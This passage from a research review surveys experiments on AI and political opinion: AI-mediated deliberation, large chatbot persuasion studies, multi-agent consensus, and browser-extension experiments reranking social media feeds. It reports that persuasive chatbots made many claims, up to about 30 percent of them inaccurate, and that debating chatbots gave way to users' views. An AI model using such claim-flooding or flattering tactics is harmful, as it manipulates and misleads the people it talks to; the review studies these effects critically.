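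People who gave an interview also felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to give an interview. They invited interviewees back a week later and recruited new people for the conditions without an interview, so the interview group included only people who were willing to return.

The people without the chart got almost no explanation, and one of them said a percentage would have made the result more believable. A vote count alone might have produced much of the gain in trust. An active control group could see the count and a short written summary of each side's reasons, which would show what the voices and personal stories add.

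More troublingly, the chart raised trust in an outcome that the researchers had staged. To make each decision look plausible, they selected the people on the chart so that most seemed to oppose the participant's choice. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side. But it shows that such a chart can make a rigged decision more acceptable as well as a fair one, so trust is a good sign only if people can check the votes behind the decision.

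### What counts as success

The main experiments can't be ranked by effect size, because a discussion that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

| Experiment | What the AI does | What counts as success | How a group could score well and still do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Drafts group statements | Endorsement and agreement | Members give way to the majority without talking to each other |
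| Vuk and colleagues | Adds missing arguments | More different arguments | Members mention arguments without weighing them |
| Li and colleagues | Prepares each member | Better reasons and more respect | Members argue well from false premises |
| Fulay and colleagues | Shows losers other people's experiences | Trust in the result | Members trust a decision that wasn't fair |

Some of these goals conflict. The Habermas Machine is meant to produce one statement that most members of a group accept, while ArgumentBot is meant to stop a group from settling too early on a few arguments. A group could use ArgumentBot to widen the discussion and then the Habermas Machine to draft a conclusion. The order might matter, because if the draft comes first, members may treat any new argument as a threat to an agreement they have already reached.

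The experiments by Tessler, Vuk, Li and their colleagues also ended without a binding decision. Agreeing is easier when nobody has to accept a loss. Researchers could add a binding decision cheaply by letting each group decide how to spend a real donation, then asking the outvoted members whether they accept the choice and would take part again.

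## Conversations between one person and one or more chatbots

Much more research tests the effect of a private chat with an AI by itself, whereas in the experiments on deliberation such a chat at most prepared people to meet others. Researchers typically assign each participant at random to a conversation with an LLM that argues for one side or to a comparison condition. Participants rate their opinions before and after, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and some researchers ask for another rating weeks or months later. Because participants never meet, researchers can randomise individuals, and a few thousand people are enough to detect differences of two or three points.

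### The largest persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the LLM's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

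Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points to the effect, and ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

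Chatbots can also shift voting intentions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, describes experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two. A chatbot that backed the candidate a person already preferred strengthened that preference slightly, while one that backed the opponent had a larger effect. Some of this difference may come from the scale, because a person who is nearly certain to vote for a candidate has little room to move further. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality.

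*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could be as persuasive as AI. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

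| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results (*p* = 0.20). The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points). The limit of ten turns per conversation favours whoever can write the most in each turn.

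### More claims, and not always true ones

Both teams think that AI persuades mainly by supplying a large number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation with an average participant, and the restricted one made about 12. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, so making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the shift by 7.5 points. The reduction was 4.2 points, which suggests that later claims add less than early ones. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the claims.

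Other results fit the explanation less well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction made three of the models slightly more persuasive but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 to 13 percentage points.

Inaccurate claims can still persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had an LLM with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

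The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

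A warning may make people harder for a chatbot to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 1,992 and 1,216 people, in which some participants read a warning before talking to a persuasive LLM. The warning reduced the shift in their opinions by about 46 percent. General warnings about writing assistants had no such effect, perhaps because an argument is easier to recognise as persuasion than a suggested sentence. However, people who have just read a warning may be reluctant to admit that the chatbot changed their minds. A later survey that looks unrelated would help show whether the warning reduced persuasion or only people's willingness to admit it.

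### How the control changes the question

In the contest with experts, conversations with the AI moved opinions about 12.9 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and 4.6 points more than conversations with elite debaters did.

| Comparison condition | What the difference measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | The whole effect of the conversation | 9.4 points on average |
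| A chat with an AI about something else | The effect of the arguments, apart from that of using a chatbot | 12.9 points |
| A short text by the same AI | What a conversation adds to a written message | 2.9 points for GPT-4o, 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| A person in the same chat | Whether the AI does better than that person | 4.6 points over elite debaters |
| Another task with an AI | What this kind of AI help adds | Questions about one's reasons compared with grammar correction |

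Much of the persuasive effect doesn't depend on conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. An AI-written leaflet would therefore have roughly 70 percent of the effect, provided people read it. The extra 3 points may not come from the exchange itself, because the conversation also contained more text. A better control would give each reader all the messages that the AI had written to somebody else, so that the reader sees as many arguments but none that respond to what they think.

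Smaller studies have not found a clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In two experiments with 811 and 838 people, reported in an early version of *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), chatbots performed about as well as paid human persuaders and static texts. These results don't necessarily contradict the larger study. Even if the 838 people were split into just two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.19 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is nearly 5 points, which is more than conversation added in the larger study. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would improve precision, but splitting them into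 more groups would reduce it.

Comparisons between chatbots and people can also be uneven in length. Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the video of the person raised it by 13.5. The median chatbot wrote 614 words, while a person speaking for a minute says about 150. The result can help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it doesn't show that an AI argues better than a person given equal time.

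### How long opinions stay changed

Most of the shift disappears within months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted some participants after one month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the contest with experts, 2,782 people rated the policies again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer detectable.

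The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank to 39 percent of its previous size each month, less than 1 percent would remain after five months, but about 14 percent remained after five to ten months.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could include some such answers, along with real changes of mind that people later reversed. The follow-up also wasn't preregistered, although people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a person.

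A survey taken right after a conversation can also miss effects that take time to develop. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared conversations that supported people's own positions with conversations in which people had to argue against their own positions. The supportive conversations softened attitudes towards opponents immediately, while arguing against one's own position may have had a delayed but more durable effect. The evidence for the delay is exploratory, and the group without AI was too small to show how attitudes would have changed anyway.

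### Opinions and actions

Getting people to act seems to require a different conversation from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), LLMs tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. A persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

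Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points). Combining all the strategies worked best for signatures (23.7 points). Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among those who already did, so a conversation can produce signatures without changing many minds.

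Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (*r* = 0.05 across 15 conditions). But with so few conditions, the true correlation could lie between about −0.5 and 0.5, and random error in each estimate pulls the result towards zero. The information strategy ranked differently on the two outcomes, which is better evidence that they diverge.

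Conversations also had large immediate effects on charitable giving. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Questions instead of arguments

An LLM can also prompt people to state the arguments that support their own position, which Enríquez (2025) calls Socratic dialogue. *Beyond argumentation* tested this in two experiments with 5,000 people on deliberation.io, a platform for deliberation research. The first experiment, on gun restrictions based on mental health, compared it with writing a reflective paragraph alone, using an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, and using an AI that corrected their grammar.

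The dialogue moderated extreme positions more than any of the three comparison conditions. The comparison with the reflective paragraph rules out the explanation that writing about the issue is enough, and the comparison with grammar correction rules out the explanation that using any AI tool makes people more moderate. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because it would move extreme answers towards the middle in every condition.

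The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which makes it less likely that they were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. After a month, the effects had lasted in only some cases, and they barely spread to issues people hadn't discussed.

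After analysing the transcripts of the gun experiment, Enríquez attributes the moderation to people considering other perspectives more, not to better arguments. This was unexpected, because the experiment's registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), describes the aim as improving the quality of arguments. The explanation is less secure than the effect itself, because the experiment randomised the dialogue and not these two features of the text. A follow-up could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks only about their own reasons or one that asks only how an opponent might see the issue.

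### When the chatbot gives way

People can also influence chatbots. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as GPS trackers for children. Some read a single statement from an LLM, some debated with a standard chatbot, and some debated with a chatbot that had personal information about them. The researchers measured the stances of both the person and the chatbot before and after.

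People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbots moved much closer to the people they were debating. Personal information increased the shifts on both sides. A change of stance by either side was most likely after a person told a personal story.

With about 89 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a few points in opinion. Its task also differed from those in the big persuasion studies, which told the LLM which side to argue for. An LLM without a firm instruction may defend its position less consistently. A person whose opinion changes takes the new opinion into later conversations, while a chatbot that changes its stance normally starts the next user's conversation from its original position. The more important consequence may be that people leave the debate believing that a well-informed opponent came to agree with them.

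### DeliberationBench

All of these studies measure how much an AI changes people's opinions, but not whether the change is good. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging this. They argue that an AI's influence is more reassuring if it shifts opinions in the same direction as these polls, in which participants read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues with fellow citizens.

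Researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. Three of the polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform, and the fourth covered AI chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to a topic and to one of six LLMs. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the LLM, which had no instruction to persuade them, and a quarter talked to it about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

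The two sets of changes were positively correlated for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant correlation. About 44 percent of those who discussed the issue said the conversation had changed their views.

One advantage of this standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on the right answer. Someone who wants higher taxes and someone who wants lower ones could both accept that a fair process should decide which influences are legitimate. The standard also does not treat every change of opinion as harm. A chatbot that explains what a bus line would cost should change some people's minds, and a benchmark that rewarded stable opinions would penalise the chatbot for that.

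Deliberative polls only work as a standard if they change people's opinions for good reasons. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this a reasonable assumption. But organisers choose the experts and write the briefings, and any slant in these would become part of the standard. A different sample of citizens might also have changed their opinions differently. The poll on chatbots had 393 American participants. If individual changes on its 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 3, the average change has a standard error of at least 0.15 points, so the direction of a small shift is uncertain.

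A chatbot and a deliberative poll can also move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll lowers support for a bus line by one point because residents learn what it costs. A chatbot could lower support by the same amount by inventing a story about a similar line that failed elsewhere, and the benchmark would treat the two as equal. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, so they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance. They also warn developers against training models to match the polls, since a perfect correlation isn't the goal.

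The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the AI conversations (+0.03). The standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell users what they want to hear, which would fit the concessions chatbots made to the people they debated.

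But part of the contrast may come from repeating the survey. In the deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, variance fell by about 6 to 7 percent even among people who didn't deliberate. If opinions start with a standard deviation of 3, that reduces the standard deviation by about 0.1, which is most of the drop that the benchmark attributes to deliberation. The rise after the AI conversations also didn't differ significantly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

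The experiment found that all six LLMs influenced people in similar ways, but it could have missed a model that pushed people in an unusual direction on a single topic. About 3,070 people discussed an assigned topic, which leaves around 43 for each combination of topic and model. Within a topic, two models would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

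### Three agents against one person

People may also encounter several AI agents at once, for example in a group chat or under a post. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people in a chat with three GPT-4o agents. On one question of fact and one of values, participants gave their opinion and confidence at the start and after each of four rounds.

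| Condition | Rounds 1 and 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Three agents oppose the person | Three oppose | Three oppose |
| Minority | One opposes, two agree | One opposes, two agree | One opposes, two agree |
| Spreading minority | One opposes, two agree | Two oppose, one agrees | Three oppose |

On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the person from the start. They changed by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than with a spreading minority, where disagreement began with a minority of the agents and spread to the others. Confidence also rose quickly when all three disagreed from the start. It rose later with a spreading minority, but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter. Watching agents change sides may have felt like seeing evidence accumulate, even though the researchers had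 scripted the switches. Differences on questions of value were smaller and less consistent.

These figures measure how much opinions changed, regardless of whether people moved towards the agents. In the published model, the coefficient for the majority is significant for absolute change (*p* = 0.012) but narrowly misses significance for signed change (*p* = 0.052). Some participants said they became surer of their original view because the agents sounded repetitive or coordinated. Others dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. With about 42 people per condition, the study was likely to detect only effects above roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so the significant effects may be overestimates.

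Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents influences people independently of what the agents say. Their design doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the arguments, because a person facing three opponents also reads more opposing arguments than a person facing one. To test this, a single agent could present all the arguments that three agents would have made, in the same order and at the same length. If three agents still changed people's opinions more, that would show that their number matters. Someone could then sway people more by running three copies of one model, even though the copies don't judge independently.

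### What happens before and after the chat

In most of these experiments, a person hears from one advocate, rates the policy and leaves. Outside the laboratory, they might mention the chatbot's argument to a friend, who could accept it or point out a flaw. To measure how the chatbot affects these friends, researchers could recruit pairs of friends, randomly choose half of the pairs, have one member of each chosen pair talk to a chatbot, and survey everyone a week later. If the chatbot users' friends shifted by about 2.6 points, a fifth of the AI's immediate effect, and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 520 pairs per condition to detect the shift reliably.

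An unopposed chatbot may move someone's opinion by 13 points, but people also encounter competing sources, and that result doesn't show what happens when a second chatbot argues the other side equally fast. Researchers could assign people to a chatbot on one side, a chatbot on the other, or both in random order. They should measure knowledge as well as opinions, because two opposing chatbots might leave someone's rating where it started but give them a much better understanding of the issue, or just more false claims from both sides.

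Finally, the researchers choose the topic and pay people to talk about it. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two turns but averaged seven, so many were willing to continue once they had started, though they might never have started such a conversation themselves. Suppose a fifth of people would start one, and the chatbot would move them by 4 points because they already know the issue well, but would move everyone else by 14. If an experiment assigned the conversation to everyone, the average effect would be 12 points, three times the effect on the people who would choose to use the chatbot. Researchers could estimate the two effects separately by asking participants which conversation they would choose and then assigning one at random regardless.

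## Field experiments on social media platforms

In a field experiment on a social media platform, people use their own accounts as usual while researchers change part of what they see. The AI is usually the algorithm that ranks their feed. Platforms run these algorithms themselves, so outside researchers long needed a company's help to test a different one. Browser extensions have made independent experiments possible.

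### How an extension changes a real feed

A browser extension is a small program that people add to their web browser and that can alter the pages they visit. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to run an experiment with one. On X, formerly Twitter, it works roughly like this:

1. A participant gives consent, installs the extension and answers a first survey.
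2. When the participant opens X, the site sends a batch of about 35 posts, which the extension intercepts before they appear on the screen.
3. The extension sends the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post, for example for hostility towards the other party.
4. The server reorders the posts according to the participant's condition, and the browser shows them as a normal feed.
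5. Now and then a short survey question appears between two posts, and a longer survey follows at the end.

Scoring posts takes time, and a slower feed could itself change people's behaviour. The control group's posts therefore go through the same steps, but the server discards the new order. In one experiment the feed took about three seconds longer to open, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay.

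Moving posts down is easier than moving them up, because the extension only receives posts the platform has already selected. To add a certain kind of post, researchers have to find it elsewhere, for instance in other participants' feeds. They can also rewrite posts or change the number of likes shown.

The method doesn't work in the platforms' mobile apps, so participants see the ordinary feed when they use them. The experiment can also change which posts the platform's algorithm selects. If the extension pushes angry posts down, participants click on fewer of them, and X's algorithm may then select fewer. The measured effect would include both the extension's reordering and the change in the algorithm's selections.

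### A week with more or less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to check every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of opponents, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. They flagged posts that expressed at least four, which made up about a tenth of the average feed.

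The team ran two ten-day experiments side by side, each with its own control group. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, one treatment group saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than its control group, and the other saw 23 percent more.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 (95 percent interval from 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (from −4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected, and chance alone would rarely produce the 4.6-degree gap between them (*p* of about 0.003). Questions asked inside the feed gave similar results, at 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 degrees colder.

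The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that the treatments differed in strength. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were flagged. One treatment cut flagged posts by 91 percent, or about 15 a day, while the other increased them by 23 percent, or about four a day. The added posts may have been unusually hostile, since the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ greatly, so these results can't show how much each hostile post matters.

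When asked within the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. These differences didn't appear in the final survey, which came one day after the treatment ended and so doesn't show how long the change in feelings lasted. Time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly. About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made, so people are unlikely to have simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

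### Five rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three ranking methods through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. The main sample had 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five methods or to the platforms' usual ranking.

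| Ranking method | What it did | Affective polarization, in standard deviations | Reported experience of the platforms, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as a conservative backing a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* |
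| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Significant at the 5 percent level. A negative value in the last column means a worse experience.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the estimated effect on polarization was negative for all five methods. Stray and colleagues acknowledge in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the experiment lacked the statistical power to determine which method works best. The combined fall in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations has a *p*-value of about 0.02, which a strict correction for the ten preregistered main outcomes would raise to about 0.24. Four of the five methods were designed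 to reduce polarization, though, so this result deserves more trust than one picked out afterwards.

The polarization index combines thermometer ratings of both parties with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each. The gap between the two ratings, which averaged 40 points, fell by 1.5 points. On its own, this fall narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* of about 0.06). People also became slightly cooler towards their own party, which contributed about as much to the result as warmer feelings towards the other one, so the smaller gap only partly reflects more goodwill between opponents.

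Treated participants spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X than the control group, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit. The researchers found no significant change in news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence.

Only a little over half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for a week, which was a condition for inclusion. This rule couldn't bias the comparison, because nobody's feed changed during their first 14 days. Later dropout could have biased it, since only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but participants in the treatment and control conditions completed the follow-up surveys at nearly the same rate.

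### Why the effects differ in size

Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about two points after one week, and Stray and colleagues found one of 1.5 points after several months. This difference is only weak evidence that the effect fades, because the first study reports warmth towards the other party and the second reports the gap between feelings towards the two parties. The second estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.1 to 3.0 points, most of which overlaps with the first.

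If the true effects differ, the most obvious reason is the strength of the treatment. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post and told participants to use X only in the browser, where they kept their feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the longer experiment spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms with the extension running. Just over half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the group's reported average was at least 46 minutes. The rankers therefore probably affected less than a fifth of the time people reported spending on social media.

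Neither experiment's sample closely represents ordinary users. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. A feed with few political posts has little political hostility to remove. The longer experiment had no such rule, but participants had to use Chrome and do at least 30 percent of their social media browsing on a computer. Its final sample came from more than 250,000 people who started the screening survey or a similar recruitment process.

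It is harder to tell how the effect depends on the length of exposure. Repeated exposure could increase the effect, or people could get used to the new feed. Comparing the answers people gave just before the November election with those they gave in January would help, although the election also changed how people felt about the parties.

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growth. Another six months with the same ranker might not reverse another two and a half years of growth.

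### When hiding toxic posts makes people feel worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic content worsened people's mental health. Their six-week experiment with 664 people used an extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier rated as toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

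The experiment included an active control group, for whom the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. Random hiding had no detectable effect on mental health. Compared with that group, people for whom the extension hid toxic posts had mental health symptoms 0.20 standard deviations higher (*p* = 0.002), so hiding posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed contact with other people. People can learn what their friends care about from reading their quarrels, even though these may be unpleasant to read. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

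The larger experiment by Stray and colleagues found no such harm. The ranker that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by 0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The results may differ because moving a post down leaves it available while hiding it removes it, or because the studies used different questionnaires. Another team should repeat the smaller experiment before a platform relies on either result.

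### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared two feeds that X already offered in 2023: an algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and changes the order, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

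About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so the study contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
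|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Significant at the 5 percent level.

If switching the algorithm off had undone its effect, overall views should have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was 0.02, and its 95 percent interval excludes a shift back of more than about 0.03. The published figures also imply that the effect of switching the algorithm on differs significantly from the sign-reversed effect of switching it off (*p* of about 0.004). The evidence for asymmetry therefore doesn't rest only on one result being significant and the other not.

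The accounts people follow may explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had added, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

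The accounts people followed are unlikely to explain the whole result. The people who switched the algorithm on were still using it when they answered the final survey, so they may also have responded to posts from accounts they didn't follow. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both which feed people chose and how they responded to a new one.

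A follow-up could test in one group of people whether followed accounts make the effect last. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed, wait seven weeks, and then randomly switch half of them back. They could also ask a random subset of those switched back to unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions returned to their old level only in that subset, this would be strong evidence for the explanation.

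### What this means for Meta's null results

In 2020, academics worked with Meta on large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the American election. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, the experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, ranked posts from like-minded sources lower, or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or on a range of other political attitudes.

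Meta's chronological-feed experiment only tested switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it, so it doesn't show that feed algorithms have no effect on politics. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching the algorithm off, but they found that switching it on changed opinions. Meta's result is therefore good evidence about what happens in the short term if a law makes existing users leave the algorithmic feed, but much weaker evidence about how the algorithm affected them when they joined.

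The asymmetry between switching an algorithm on and switching it off helps explain the results on policy opinions, but not those on affective polarization, which didn't change when X's algorithm was switched on or when Meta's was switched off. The rankers that did reduce affective polarization targeted particular content, such as hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed can be just as hostile as an algorithmic one. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks this difference between the interventions is the most likely reason for the different results.

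X's algorithm in 2023 also favoured conservative posts, and no one has shown that Meta's algorithm similarly led people to follow persuasive accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. This fits their explanation because leaving also removes the posts of followed accounts, but it changes much else about a person's day.

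### What a few changed feeds can't show

All these experiments changed feeds for a tiny share of users, while everyone else kept posting as before. Suppose a senator's angriest posts get the most attention. If an experiment hides them from 200 of her followers, she won't notice, so she has no reason to write differently. But if the platform hid them from everyone, she would lose much of her audience and might adopt a calmer tone.

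Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make the benefits larger. They cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material, which would spread the effect to their contacts. These predictions are reasonable, but creators can also learn what raises a classifier's score. The senator might keep the same attack and add a touching personal story, because the ranker gives higher scores to compassion and personal experience. A small experiment can't show which response would be more common.

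Measuring the effect on creators and contacts would require assigning whole communities to a ranker, because one person's feed affects what others read (interference). Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge in their guide that browser extensions installed by individuals aren't suited to this. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building tools that let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose or create their own feeds. If 60 communities wanted a calmer feed, researchers could randomly choose 30 to get it first and see whether their members begin to write differently. This would avoid the self-selection that comes from comparing people who choose the feed with those who don't.

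### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

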